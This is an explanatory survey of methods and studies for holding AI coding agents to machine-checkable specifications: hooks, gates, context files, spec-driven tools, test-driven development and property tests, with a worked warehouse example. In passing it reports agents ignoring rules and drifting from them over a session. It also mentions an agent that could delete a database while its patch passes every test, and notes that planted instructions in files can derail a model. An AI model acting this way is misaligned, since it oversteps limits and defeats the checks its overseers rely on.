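# Holding AI coding agents to machine-checkable specifications

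## What it means to hold a coding agent to a specification

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to change software. A person gives it a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot are well-known examples. A specification states what a piece of software must or must not do, and is separate from the code that does it. Programmers write many specifications in prose for other people to read, but some specifications are machine-checkable, meaning that a program can examine or run the code and return pass or fail without a person or a language model having to judge. Holding a coding agent to a specification means using such checks to determine which of its changes are accepted.

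### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns it into an agent by sending it a prompt, carrying out the action that the reply requests, and sending back the result. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents Ark, an agent kept small to make its parts easy to see, with a central loop of 18 lines of Python. On each pass, the harness sends the model the task, some standing instructions and a record of every action so far with its output, because the model retains nothing between requests. The reply names one of five tools: list the files in a directory, read a file, search for text, run the project's tests, or finish. The harness runs the tool, adds the output to the record and begins the next pass. If a test fails, the next prompt includes the failure message, which is how an agent can correct its own mistakes.

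The loop ends when the model requests the finish tool and supplies a patch (a line-by-line list of changes), or when the harness reaches its limit on passes. Commercial agents are far larger than Ark, but Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes much the same cycle of gathering context, acting and verifying. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of 13 open-source agents, describes them as different combinations of basic loops rather than separate types.

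In Ark, the model chooses whether to run the tests and declares when the work is finished. But the harness inspects the final patch, and if that inspection yields nothing usable, the loop continues.

### Instructions and gates

A specification can enter this loop as text that the model reads before it acts, usually in a context file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of each session. It can also be a gate, a check that blocks a change until the change passes. A gate may run at the finish step inside the loop, or later on the server that merges changes into the shared code. Claude Code and some other agents let users build gates from hooks, user-supplied commands that the harness runs at fixed points. *YUL* (2026) explains that when a hook blocks an action, the model receives the hook's message instead of the action's result and can try again.

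Anthropic's *Hooks guide* says that a hook always runs, whereas an instruction has an effect only if the model chooses to act on it. *Introducing Consort* (2026), which describes a framework for test-driven work with agents, goes further and treats a control that the worker can ignore as no control. That is a little too strong, since instructions plainly change what agents do, but agents fail to follow them often enough to matter.

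Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, added one rule to the context files of 86 benchmark tasks, telling the agent to put a fixed marker comment under the first line of every Python function it added or modified. The rule is easy to follow, and a script can check it. Depending on the wording, Claude Opus 5 complied fully in 64 to 78% of sessions and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 in 17 to 72%. Two open-weight models running in a different harness never exceeded 21%. Phrasing the rule as a condition ("if you add or modify...") led to lower compliance than a direct order in all three pairings where wording made a significant difference. Giving a reason for the rule helped one model, hurt another and made no difference to Opus 5.

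Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied real projects instead. They extracted instructions from 621 versions of context files, used a language model to write small scripts that test for compliance, and ran the scripts on changes that agents had made under those files. Only 2,053 of the 14,902 candidate instructions could be measured; the others were too vague, left no trace in the files, couldn't be checked by a script or never applied to a change. Agents always followed 54.4% of the measured instructions, never followed 37.3%, and followed the few others some of the time. These figures are rough, because half of the instructions had three relevant changes or fewer, and in a manual spot check only 71% of the scripts tested what the instruction asked for. Still, the split persisted among instructions with at least five relevant changes, so a reviewer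 who checks a handful of rules and finds them obeyed has learned little about the rest.

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) directly compares giving an agent rules as text with enforcing them. The tool of the same name translates the rules in a context file into executable checks and reports violations back to the agent. Sharma ran an agent on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real issues in Python projects. The agent delivered patches free of violations in 67.0% of tasks with the rules as text alone, and in 88.3% with the checks. When a second language model reviewed the patches instead, the figure was 50.3%, worse than with no review.

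The comparison somewhat favors ContextCov, because Sharma scored every patch with the same checks that gave the agent feedback. It shows that agents fix the violations a check reports. Whether they also follow the written rules depends on how well the checks match those rules, and human annotators judged about 83% of a sample of reported violations to be genuine. The agent resolved 57.3% of the issues with the checks and 53.0% without, so enforcement did not hinder its repairs. Thirty-five patches still broke a rule after ContextCov's limit of five correction rounds, and a merge gate would have blocked them.

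### Constraining the code and constraining the commands

Some of the rules in Sharma's study govern an agent's actions rather than its code. For instance, the context file for Microsoft's editor VS Code forbids agents to run `npm run compile`. Inspecting the finished patch can't reveal whether an agent broke that rule, so ContextCov puts a wrapper in front of the `npm` program that blocks the command before it runs.

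A specification can constrain the code an agent delivers or the commands it runs along the way. Constraints on commands matter because some commands do damage that no later check can undo. An agent may, for example, delete a database while producing a patch that passes every test. For anything that must never happen, Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) recommends hooks and permissions over written rules, because a model can fail to follow a rule in a long session or when a file it reads contains planted instructions. Even these mechanisms have a limited purpose. Sharma distinguishes guardrails, which keep an agent from damaging a repository by mistake, from sandboxes, which contain a hostile program at the operating-system level.

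Most evidence on specifications concerns delivered code, partly because researchers can inspect it. An instruction like "run the linter" (a program that flags suspect or badly styled code) leaves no trace in the saved files. When Voria and colleagues dropped instructions that they could not verify from files, the share of instructions about building and running the software fell from 8.8% to 2.9%. Some studies do examine the commands an agent runs. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites AgentSpec, a system that enforces policies while the agent runs, as blocking the great majority of unsafe actions. But a good result for commands is not evidence about code, or vice versa.

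### A small example, and the terms it needs

Suppose a warehouse system has a function, `reserve(stock, qty)`, that sets goods aside for an order. If there is enough stock, the function must reduce it by the quantity ordered. If there is not, the function must refuse and change nothing. It must never leave the stock negative.

Testing the function requires knowing the right answer. If the stock is ten and a customer orders three, seven should remain. The source of that expected answer is called the oracle, and it may be a person, an older version of the program or a formula. An agent can also supply the expected answer, but it may have misunderstood the task in the same way when it wrote the code.

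The plain-words statement is already close to a contract, which consists of a precondition (what the caller must ensure) and a postcondition (what the function then guarantees). The function must handle a shortage by refusing, so the refusal is part of the postcondition, and having enough stock is not a precondition. A precondition might be that the quantity is a positive whole number, which the statement above leaves out. The requirement that stock never be negative is an invariant, a condition that must hold at every step or after every operation. It also applies to every other function that accesses the stock.

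A verifier is a tool that accepts code only with a checked proof that the code meets its specification. Dafny, Verus and Lean appear most often in work on coding agents.

### What a pass establishes

Checks differ in how many cases they cover. Tests cover finitely many inputs, run-time checks cover each execution as it happens, and proofs cover all possible inputs (Lahiri, 2026, *Intent Formalization*). The table compares the main kinds of check in this respect.

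| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Example tests: chosen inputs with expected outputs | The code is right on those inputs | Every other input |
| Properties: a general statement, tried on many generated inputs | None of the generated inputs broke the statement | Inputs that the generator missed, and behaviour outside the statement |
| Types: declarations of the kind of value each name may hold | Under a strict type system, no run uses one kind of value where the code needs another | Whether the value is correct; subtracting the quantity twice still gives a number |
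| State models: allowed states and steps, which a tool explores | No sequence of steps that the tool explored leads to a forbidden state | Whether the code behaves as the model does |
| Dependency rules: which parts of the code may import which | The code contains no forbidden import | What the code does, and links that imports do not show, such as a shared database table |
| Contracts at run time: conditions that the program tests as it runs | Every call so far has kept the contract | Calls that have not happened yet |
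| Contracts with proofs | Every input that meets the precondition gives a result that meets the postcondition | Whether the contract is the right one, and whether the compiler, machine and verifier are sound |

The kinds of check in the table supplement one another, so a team that has proofs still has a use for tests. Ranking proof highest is roughly fair for a single function, but a check's value depends on how much of the required behavior it specifies as well as how many cases it covers. A dependency rule applies to every import in a code base, yet a program that satisfies it can be wrong in everything it does. A proof can be just as narrow. If the only thing proved about `reserve` is that stock never becomes negative, a function that refuses every order passes, but it fails a single test that checks that reserving three items from a stock of ten leaves seven.

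None of them can establish whether the specification matches what its author meant. Lahiri argues that only the user can judge this, so the hard part is turning informal intent into checkable statements.

### Older ideas, and why agents revived them

Nearly all of this predates coding agents. Leroy's *How can we reason about software?* (2021) begins the history of program proof with Alan Turing's 1949 paper on checking a large routine. In *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967), Floyd attached a proposition to each arrow of a program's flowchart. One then proves, for every command, that if the proposition on the arrow leading in is true, the proposition on the arrow leading out will also be true. Together, these proofs establish a result about the whole program. Floyd also saw that a machine might do most of the work, with the programmer writing propositions only at the entrances and at one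 point in each innermost loop.

Two years later Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, moved the method from flowcharts to program text, with the notation

P {Q} R

which means that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q completes. P is the precondition and R the description of the result. The guarantee is conditional twice over: it assumes that Q does complete, which needs a proof of its own, and that the machine and the programming language behave as the axioms describe. Hoare expected the practice to stay rare until much more powerful proof techniques appeared.

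Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, brought these conditions into everyday programming to make software more reliable. The Eiffel tutorial *ET: Design by Contract* explains them through a bank deposit. The caller must supply a non-negative amount and gets an updated balance in return; the routine must update the balance but doesn't have to handle negative amounts. Test-driven development, which Kent Beck and other advocates of extreme programming popularised around 2000, requires less mathematics but more discipline. The programmer writes a failing test, writes code that passes it, then tidies the code while keeping the tests passing. In 2017, Neal Ford, Rebecca Parsons and Pat Kua applied the idea to software structure. Their architectural fitness function, as quoted in O'Reilly's *Fitness Functions*, gives "an objective integrity assessment" of some characteristic of a system's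 design. O'Reilly compares it to test-driven development, with tests for architectural goals instead of features.

These methods take effort, and many teams relied mainly on a colleague reading the code. But as Lahiri points out, agents produce code faster than people can review it, and the code tends to look right even where it is wrong. Reviewers therefore have more to read and catch fewer errors per hour. Agents have also made the alternative more practical. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) observes that custom checks now take much less effort to build, because agents can write structural tests and linters themselves.

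The checks need not be new. In *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?*, van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls (2026) held a focus group with 22 practitioners and researchers, who agreed that the existing tools for validating human code remain the right basis for validating code from agents. They also agreed that writing the architectural guardrails remains a human task. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* gives a reason that applies well beyond architecture: no check can establish correctness if the person never clearly specified what they wanted.

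## Writing the request down as a structured specification

Someone has to decide what software should do before anyone can write a check for it. In spec-driven development, a person and a coding agent first write a structured requirements document, usually called a spec, and the agent then writes the code from it. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) distinguishes specs, which matter only to the tasks that create or change one piece of functionality, from context files, which apply to every session in a code base.

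The usual alternative to a specification is to type a request and see what comes back. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) gives the example of asking an agent to add photo sharing to an app. The agent has to guess which file formats to accept, how large a photo may be and who may delete one. A spec for the same feature might state that users can upload JPEG or PNG files of up to 10 MB and that only the uploader can delete them.

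Amazon's Kiro introduced the approach in July 2025, according to *Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (2026). A year later, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, counted 470,795 spec files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories, 92% of them first committed in 2026.

### From requirements to code in three tools

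The agent built into Kiro, a code editor, writes three documents before it writes any code. The first, `requirements.md`, lists user stories ("As a customer, I want...") with acceptance criteria in the form "Given... When... Then...". The second, `design.md`, covers topics such as architecture, data models and error handling. The third, `tasks.md`, divides the work into tasks and lists the numbers of the requirements each task serves. The user then runs the tasks one by one and reviews the changes from each.

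GitHub's Spec Kit adds a similar procedure to whichever agent a team already uses. The team first writes a "constitution", a file of principles that apply to every change. For each piece of work, the user types one command to specify it, another to plan the technical approach and a third to break the plan into tasks, which the agent then implements. The user is supposed to review and correct the documents at each stage. The documents contain many checklists, covering unanswered questions and breaches of the constitution among other things, but the agent interprets these itself, so a ticked box reflects only a model's judgment.

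Tessl goes furthest in having people maintain the spec instead of the code. In the private beta that Böckeler tried in September 2025, each spec corresponded to one code file. It described the file's behavior and its interface to other code, with tags for what to generate and test. The command `tessl build` generated the code, with a comment at the top telling people not to edit it. To change the program, people edited the spec and ran the command again.

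Most of what these tools produce is prose. The table separates the parts that a program can check from those that need a reader.

| Output | What a program can check | What needs a reader |
|---|---|---|
| User stories and acceptance criteria | That every story has numbered criteria; the behavior itself only after someone turns a criterion into a test | Whether the criteria describe what the user wants |
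| Constitution, design and plan | Single rules that someone has rewritten as checks, such as a ban on certain imports | Whether the design is sensible and the code follows it |
| Task list | That every requirement number appears under some task | Whether doing the task would meet the requirement |
| Tessl's interface section and test tags | That the code offers the listed functions, and that the resulting tests pass | Whether the tests cover the behavior described |

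Kiro's acceptance criteria are less checkable than they look. They resemble Gherkin, a notation that tools such as Cucumber can run as tests, but Cucumber needs a programmer to write code that carries out each "Given", "When" and "Then". A Markdown file that uses the same words has no such code connecting it to the program. Web APIs can be checked more directly. A team can describe an API in the OpenAPI format, and the tool Specmatic then compares the running service with the description and fails the build if they differ.

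### Spec-first, spec-anchored and spec-as-source

Böckeler sorted the tools into three levels according to what happens to the spec after the agent has written the code. Piskala defines the levels as follows:

- **Spec-first:** the team writes a spec to guide the initial implementation, and may then discard it or let it go out of date.
- **Spec-anchored:** the team keeps the spec for as long as the software lives and updates it whenever the behavior changes, with tests to reveal any mismatch.
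- **Spec-as-source:** people edit only the spec, and a tool generates all of the code from it.

Piskala recommends the least rigor that removes ambiguity, which for most long-lived production systems means spec-anchored work. Spec-as-source suits fields where people already trust the code generator. Automotive suppliers, for example, draw control algorithms as diagrams in Simulink and generate C code that nobody edits by hand.

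In 2025, Böckeler judged both Kiro and Spec Kit to be spec-first in practice. Kiro now keeps a spec for each feature and updates it, while Spec Kit's documentation has left the choice to the team since June 2026. Teams may still leave their specs unmaintained. Agarwal and colleagues found that 81.5% of spec files in 266 active repositories had only one recorded commit. That figure overstates the neglect, because OpenSpec, the most common tool in the sample, creates a separate spec for each change and moves it to an archive afterwards, which cuts off its recorded history.

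Practitioners told Agarwal and colleagues that specs and code stop matching in two ways. Suppose a spec sets sessions to expire after 30 minutes. If the agent implements 60, the code has drifted from the spec. If the team later decides on 60 and changes only the code, the spec has decayed. A check can detect the mismatch in both cases, but a person has to decide whether the spec or the code is wrong.

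### The reservation function as numbered requirements

The warehouse function `reserve(stock, qty)` is small enough to specify in a table. Each requirement has a trigger, a condition and a required response.

| No. | Trigger | Condition | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | A caller asks to reserve `qty` units | `qty` is no greater than `stock` | Reduce `stock` by `qty` and confirm |
| R2 | A caller asks to reserve `qty` units | `qty` is greater than `stock` | Refuse and leave `stock` unchanged |
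| R3 | Any operation on the stock finishes | None | `stock` is zero or more |

Separating the condition from the response makes it easier to try unusual values. Under R1, a request for zero units succeeds because zero is never greater than the stock. The warehouse staff may accept that, or they may want a zero reported as a typing mistake. R1 also allows negative quantities, which make the stock count wrong. For example, reserving −3 units from a stock of ten leaves 13.

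Partial fulfilment is harder to spot. The requirements are clear for a single product, where a request for twelve cups from a stock of ten gets no cups. But if a customer orders three kettles and twelve cups together, that takes two calls, and the call for the kettles succeeds before the call for the cups fails. "Leave `stock` unchanged" keeps the cup count the same, but no requirement covers whether the kettles should stay reserved or be released.

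An agent working from the plain-words version would settle both points itself, probably without mentioning them. Suppose the warehouse decides that callers must ask for a positive whole number, and that each call is independent of the others, so the kettles stay reserved. Nobody could have worked out these business decisions from the code. Some of the practitioners whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed valued the drafting stage because reading the agent's draft showed them how it had understood the request and what they had not yet decided.

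### Experiments on prose instructions

Most controlled experiments on how much such written information helps an agent have used context files, which researchers can easily add or remove. The results apply to specs only indirectly, since a context file describes a project and a spec describes a task, but both are text that a model may or may not act on.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite and on 138 new tasks from 12 less popular Python repositories. The agents attempted every task both without a context file and with a model-generated one. They also attempted the 138 new tasks with the context file written by the project's developers. Hidden tests determined success.

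Compared with having no file, the generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and 2% on the new tasks, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files increased the cost of a task by 20 to 23%, and developers' files by up to 19%. The agents responded to the files. They used a package manager called `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise, and they ran more tests and read more files. Repository overviews, which are commonly recommended, did not help them reach the relevant files sooner.

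Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, measured how a project's AGENTS.md file affects an agent's run time and its use of tokens (the units of text that a model processes). They had Codex recreate 124 small changes from 10 repositories, each once with the file and once without it. They inspected 50 of the tasks to check that the agent had made a serious attempt, but did not otherwise measure correctness.

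With the file, the median run time fell 28.64%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and the median number of output tokens fell 16.58%. The median total token count, which includes the text the model reads, barely changed.

The two studies' results don't necessarily conflict, because one measured success and dollar cost, while the other measured time and tokens, on smaller tasks and with files selected for their content. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) suggests how a file can save time without making the result more correct. One project's file warned that the full test suite took over 20 minutes. With that warning in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. This finding comes from only five tasks, and Khatri noticed it after the fact. Across all 15 Claude Code tasks and 17 Codex tasks, context files made no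 detectable difference to correctness for either agent, though an experiment this small would often miss even a 30-point effect. In the near misses Khatri examined, the agents had usually made an engineering mistake that no fact about the repository would have prevented.

#### Prohibitions and advice

In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of rule help. They ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 on 58 tasks that it had solved once or twice in three earlier attempts, and changed only the context file. On 35 tasks, they also removed one rule at a time from a set of 18.

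The agent solved 50.0% of the 58 tasks without rules and between 56.9% and 63.8% with them. Rules taken at random from other projects did as well as hand-picked ones, which led Zhang and colleagues to suggest that having rules at all matters more than what they contain. However, in another of their experiments, the agent solved an average of 60.3% over three runs without any rules, and most of the benefit disappears when measured against that figure.

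The finding in the title comes from the removals, but the data don't fully support it. Removing a rule lowered the success rate by more than five points in three cases, all prohibitions such as "do not refactor unrelated code", and raised it by more than five points in four cases, all positive advice such as "follow code style". This pattern loses its statistical support if the threshold is ten points instead of five. When the researchers gave the agent one rule at a time, the prohibition on installing dependencies, one of the three rules that had seemed helpful, was among the most harmful.

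A better reason to prefer prohibitions is that many of them are easier to enforce. A script can compare a project's list of dependencies before and after a change, but it can't easily determine whether an agent has "handled edge cases".

#### Adherence over a session

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) used a rule much like the one in Tsuchida and colleagues' experiment, requiring the agent to put a marker comment at the start of every function it wrote or modified. Over 1,650 Claude Code sessions, he varied the context file's length from 25 to 500 lines, the rule's position, the number of files, and whether a second file contradicted the rule.

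None of these made a detectable difference. The agent marked 60.0% of functions when the file was shortest and 64.0% when it was longest. Compliance was 63.7% without the contradiction and 64.1% with it.

Compliance did fall as sessions went on. On average, each additional function the agent wrote had 5.6% lower odds of carrying the marker. At that rate, a 70% chance of compliance would fall to about 57% after ten more functions. McMillan had not planned to test this, and the decline was very uneven. It was steep when the agent built an analytics dashboard, but a task that added user login showed no overall downward trend.

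McMillan found no harm from 500 lines and Zhang and colleagues found none from 50 rules, so these results do not support the common assumption that a long context file is itself the problem. Microsoft's *Instructions Hygiene* (2026) warns that such files tend only to grow, which can make an agent less effective, and that newer models need less step-by-step coaching. Removing outdated rules still makes sense for reasons other than length. But a team whose agent keeps missing a rule will probably gain more from checking that the agent follows it than from moving it closer to the top of the file. In *EviACT* (2026), an agent solved 72.7% of SWE-bench Lite tasks when it only read the check results and 81.0% when a failed check blocked its next step.

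### Comparisons with direct prompting

There is much less evidence for specs themselves. A fair test would give the same agent the same tasks with and without the spec-driven procedure, and none of the larger studies does this. Agarwal and colleagues describe the existing evidence as limited. They found one analysis of pull requests, which identified spec-driven work by signs such as linked issues. The rest were small studies, including one with 14 students, and frameworks evaluated by their own developers.

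Two benchmark results bear on whether written specifications help coding agents, but neither isolates their effect. *Spec Kit Agents* (2026) reports that a Spec Kit workflow solved 56.5% of SWE-bench Lite tasks, and 58.2% with added hooks that ground each stage in the existing repository. Both versions used specs, so the difference reflects the hooks. *CodeSpec* (2026) describes a system that turns a feature request into executable specifications and enforces them. On the smallest split of FeatureBench, the system had a pass rate of 70.7%, 5.4 points above the best competing agent system running the same model, and it beat general-purpose agents by more. This is encouraging for machine-checkable specifications, but it reveals little about Markdown documents, and the competing systems differed in more than their use of specs.

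The remaining evidence is testimony. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built spec-driven tools themselves. Most believed that specs made agents more reliable, but they could not separate this effect from improvements in the models over the same period. One team that ran its own comparison reported on Reddit that spec-driven runs used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long, and that the team "couldn't prove it improved the code".

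Companies that sell tools or consulting have supplied many of the other figures. *Spec-Driven Development with AI* (2026), by the software consultancy OrangeLoops, describes a project in which Spec Kit and Claude Code worked through 195 tasks in about two hours of code generation, and testing, debugging and review then took four days. There was no second version of the project for comparison. Piskala mentions controlled studies in which refined specs cut errors by up to 50%, but cites only an article on the news site InfoQ and another on Red Hat's developer site in that passage.

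Agarwal and colleagues propose a more informative experiment, in which developers would write a spec and give it to the agent, write one and withhold it, or write none. If withholding the spec made no difference, the benefit would come from making people think before they delegate, and any habit of planning might work just as well.

### Objections and replies

Böckeler's criticisms come from her own trials, and the tools have changed since. Her first complaint was that they gave her too much to read, and she would rather have reviewed code. Kiro turned a small bug into four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit produced many repetitive files for a modest feature, and she thought she could have built the feature with ordinary agent assistance in the time it took to run the tool and review the files.

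Advocates reply that nobody should use the full procedure for small jobs, and most users don't. Some toolmakers also told Agarwal and colleagues that they find a concise spec less tiring to review than code. But agents often write long specs, and most users in the study read them only in part or had another agent review them. A person's approval means very little if they have read neither the spec nor the code.

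Agents also ignored parts of the documents. In one of Böckeler's trials, Spec Kit's research step correctly described classes that already existed in the code, but the agent treated the descriptions as new requirements and generated the classes again. At other times it took a principle in the constitution much too far.

Piskala answers that traditional design documents are advisory whereas specs are enforced, because tests fail when the code departs from them. This is a good answer for a team that runs its scenarios through Cucumber or its interface descriptions through Specmatic. It would not have helped with the duplicated classes, since the notes were plain prose. It is also hard to reconcile with Piskala's own spec-first level, at which the team may abandon the spec once the code exists. Checks can also miss changes they should catch. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), an audit of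 agent work under such controls, gives examples of undeclared changes that were recorded as clean or absorbed into a new baseline.

A broader objection is that writing specs first brings back waterfall development, in which a team completes the requirements and design before it starts to program, and learns too late what it got wrong. Böckeler argues that small, iterative steps have proved the best way to stay in control, and doubts that large specs written in advance fit with them. Piskala also recommends small increments, with a human check after each. Practitioners seem to work this way already. Many revise their specs while building, and some make a prototype first when they have only a vague idea of what they want. Agents also reduce the work of writing and changing a spec, since they can draft one in minutes and revise it as quickly. Teams that treat the first draft as settled still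 risk discovering their mistakes too late.

Böckeler sees a closer precedent for spec-as-source in model-driven development, which she practised early in her career. Teams described a program in diagrams or a special-purpose language, and custom generators turned the description into code. It never caught on for business applications because it imposed too much overhead and too many constraints. Language models remove some of that burden because they accept ordinary prose and need no custom generator. But tools could help authors write complete and consistent models in the older languages because those had a fixed structure, which prose lacks. She worries that spec-as-source could combine the inflexibility of model-driven development with the unpredictability of language models.

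Piskala's case study of Simulink shows that generating code from a model can succeed. But engineers who use Simulink rely on a certified generator, which guarantees that the C code behaves as the model does. When Böckeler generated code from the same Tessl spec several times, she got different code. She could make the results more repeatable by adding more detail to the spec, but a spec with enough detail becomes pseudo-code, which Piskala lists as a common mistake.

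## Writing the tests before the agent writes the code

In test-driven development, the tests come before the code, so the agent has a definite target and nobody can tailor the tests to existing code.

Requirements R1 and R2 for the warehouse function lead to three tests. The tests assume that `reserve` returns two values, the remaining stock and whether it accepted the request.

```python
def test_takes_stock():
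    assert reserve(10, 3) == (7, True)

def test_refuses_a_shortage():
    assert reserve(10, 12) == (10, False)

def test_allows_everything_on_the_shelf():
    assert reserve(10, 10) == (0, True)
```

The warehouse manager could check these numbers without reading any other code. The last test covers the boundary between the two requirements, where it is easy to write `<` instead of `<=` and reject an order for all ten.

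### Red, green, refactor

Test-driven development works in small cycles of red, green and refactor, where red and green are the colours many tools use for failing and passing tests. An agent working on `reserve` would add the first test and run it against an empty function to confirm that it fails (red). It would then write just enough code to pass, `return stock - qty, True`, and run the test again (green). If the code needed tidying, the agent would tidy it and rerun the test (refactor). Next it would add the second test, which would fail because the function accepts the order and returns a stock of −2. Both tests would pass once the agent added a comparison of `qty` with `stock`.

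The third test may pass the first time if the agent happened to write `qty <= stock`. There is then no evidence that the test can fail, so a careful agent would temporarily change the comparison to `<`, check that the test fails, and change it back.

The reason a test fails matters too. A test can fail because it doesn't compile or a library is missing, but neither failure shows that the test can detect the missing behaviour. In *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, a survey of 87 works, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) use the full name "test-driven development" only when a relevant failure comes before the code and the tests then protect a real improvement in structure. None of the 16 studies they break down step by step documents all three steps, so there is almost no direct evidence about the complete cycle.

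Some evidence supports the red step. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested an agent running Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open-weight model, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench issues screened by people for quality. The agent wrote a test to reproduce each issue, and the system ran that test with and without the agent's patch. If the test passed both times, it had not reproduced the issue, so the system gave the patch no credit and searched elsewhere. The system solved 52.8% of the issues with this check and 47.4% without the second run, which was hardly more than the 46.8% solved by a baseline with eight attempts per issue. The system checked for the failure after the agent had written the patch, so this was not strict test-driven development, but the comparison isolates the value of knowing that a test can fail.

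Agents often follow the cycle only because of instructions in a text file. Several developers publish such instructions as reusable "skills" that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. The survey by Liang and colleagues shows that these skills differ in which steps they include. The skills from Superpowers and Addy Osmani set out all three steps, while Matt Pocock's leaves refactoring to a separate review. Another resource, Probity, describes checks that block an agent's actions. A team could build such a check for the red step with a hook that rejects edits to source files until the test runner has recorded a failed assertion.

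### Four practices that share the name

Researchers and toolmakers also use "test-driven" for several practices that don't require anyone to see a test fail before the code is written. The survey groups these practices by what the tests influence.

| Practice | What happens | Applied to `reserve` |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in the prompt | The model reads the tests before it writes the code, and may never run them | The prompt includes the three tests above |
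| Repair from test failures | The agent runs code that it has already written, reads the failures and revises | The agent sees −2 where the test expects a refusal, and edits the function |
| Choosing among candidates | The system runs the tests on several finished versions and keeps the best one | Of five versions, the system keeps the only one that passes all three tests |
| Hidden tests for scoring | An evaluator runs the tests after the agent has stopped | The agent never sees the tests, and the result goes into a benchmark table |

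These practices can raise a success rate in different ways. Tests in the prompt give the model more information about the task, repair gives it another attempt, and selection gives the system more programs to choose from. Hidden tests can't help the agent, though most scores in this field come from them. A comparison of agents "with tests" and "without tests" is therefore of little use unless it separates these practices. The information alone can help. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) found that tests in the prompt raised accuracy even when the instructions told models not to use them.

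### Properties, and what random inputs miss

Three examples leave nearly every input untried. A property-based test checks a general rule on many generated inputs, for which the usual Python library is Hypothesis:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(stock=st.integers(0, 2**32 - 1),
       qty=st.integers(1, 2**32 - 1))
def test_every_unit_is_accounted_for(stock, qty):
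    left, accepted = reserve(stock, qty)
    assert accepted == (qty <= stock)
    assert left == (stock - qty if accepted else stock)
```

The formula serves as the oracle, so nobody has to work out an expected answer for each input. When an input breaks the rule, Hypothesis looks for a simpler one that also breaks it, which makes the fault easier to find. Without the first assertion, a function that refused every order would pass. The rule is close to the function's postcondition.

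A property-based test covers only the inputs that the tool generates, and this can be a severe limit. Suppose that the agent has written `<` instead of `<=`. For any given stock level, the function then goes wrong for exactly one quantity out of roughly 2^32, or 4.3 billion. If the tool draws 1,000 quantities at random, each equally likely, the chance of hitting the bad one is

1 − (1 − 1/2^32)^1000 ≈ 1000/2^32 ≈ 0.00000023

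or about 2 in 10 million. It would take some 3 billion draws to have an even chance.

A clean run does rule out faults that affect many inputs. If M inputs drawn independently at random all pass, then with 95% confidence the true failure rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/M). Mohsin and colleagues use this formula to bound the share of a program's faulty variants that a test might miss, but the arithmetic is the same for inputs. For 1,000 draws the bound is about 0.3%, so nearly 13 million of 2^32 possible values could still fail.

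Hypothesis does better than this because it favours small and extreme values over an even spread. The person writing the test can also help by narrowing the range. If both numbers come from 0 to 100, about one pair in a hundred falls on the boundary, so 1,000 draws are almost certain to expose the mistake. The plain test `reserve(10, 10)` catches it every time. Known boundaries therefore belong in example tests, while property tests are better used to find cases nobody thought of.

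### Asking a small model to test first

Telling an agent to follow test-driven development can backfire. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) measured regressions on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each task comes with tests that passed before the change and should still pass afterwards, so regressions are easy to count. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder 30B, compressed to fit on consumer hardware, under three conditions: its default prompt, that prompt plus instructions to write tests before code, and a version that also had a map of the tests at risk.

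The TDAD tool builds this map by parsing the project and linking tests to source files through file names, function calls and imports, then saves it as a plain text file. The agent gets a 20-line note with instructions to fix the bug, look up the tests for the files it changed, run them and repair any failures.

| | Default prompt | Test-first instructions | Instructions and test map |
|---|---|---|---|
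| Issues solved | 31% | 31% | 29% |
| Patches produced | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Existing tests broken | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Alonso and colleagues give two explanations for the rise from 6.08% to 9.94%. Long instructions used up prompt space that a small model needed for code, and the agent attempted more ambitious fixes that changed more files. They conclude that small models benefit more from knowing which tests to check than from a procedure for writing tests.

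A few patches that broke many tests account for most of the difference, though the explanations above are plausible. With the test-first instructions, the agent's patches for two issues in the Django web framework broke all 251 of the tests that should have kept passing. Under the default prompt, the agent had produced no patch for either issue, so it could not break anything there. Those 251 failures exceed the entire increase of 237. The map lowered the total by 407 failures, and two issues in the astronomy library Astropy account for 390 of them. For one of those two issues, the agent with the map produced no patch. The share of patches that broke something did not fall.

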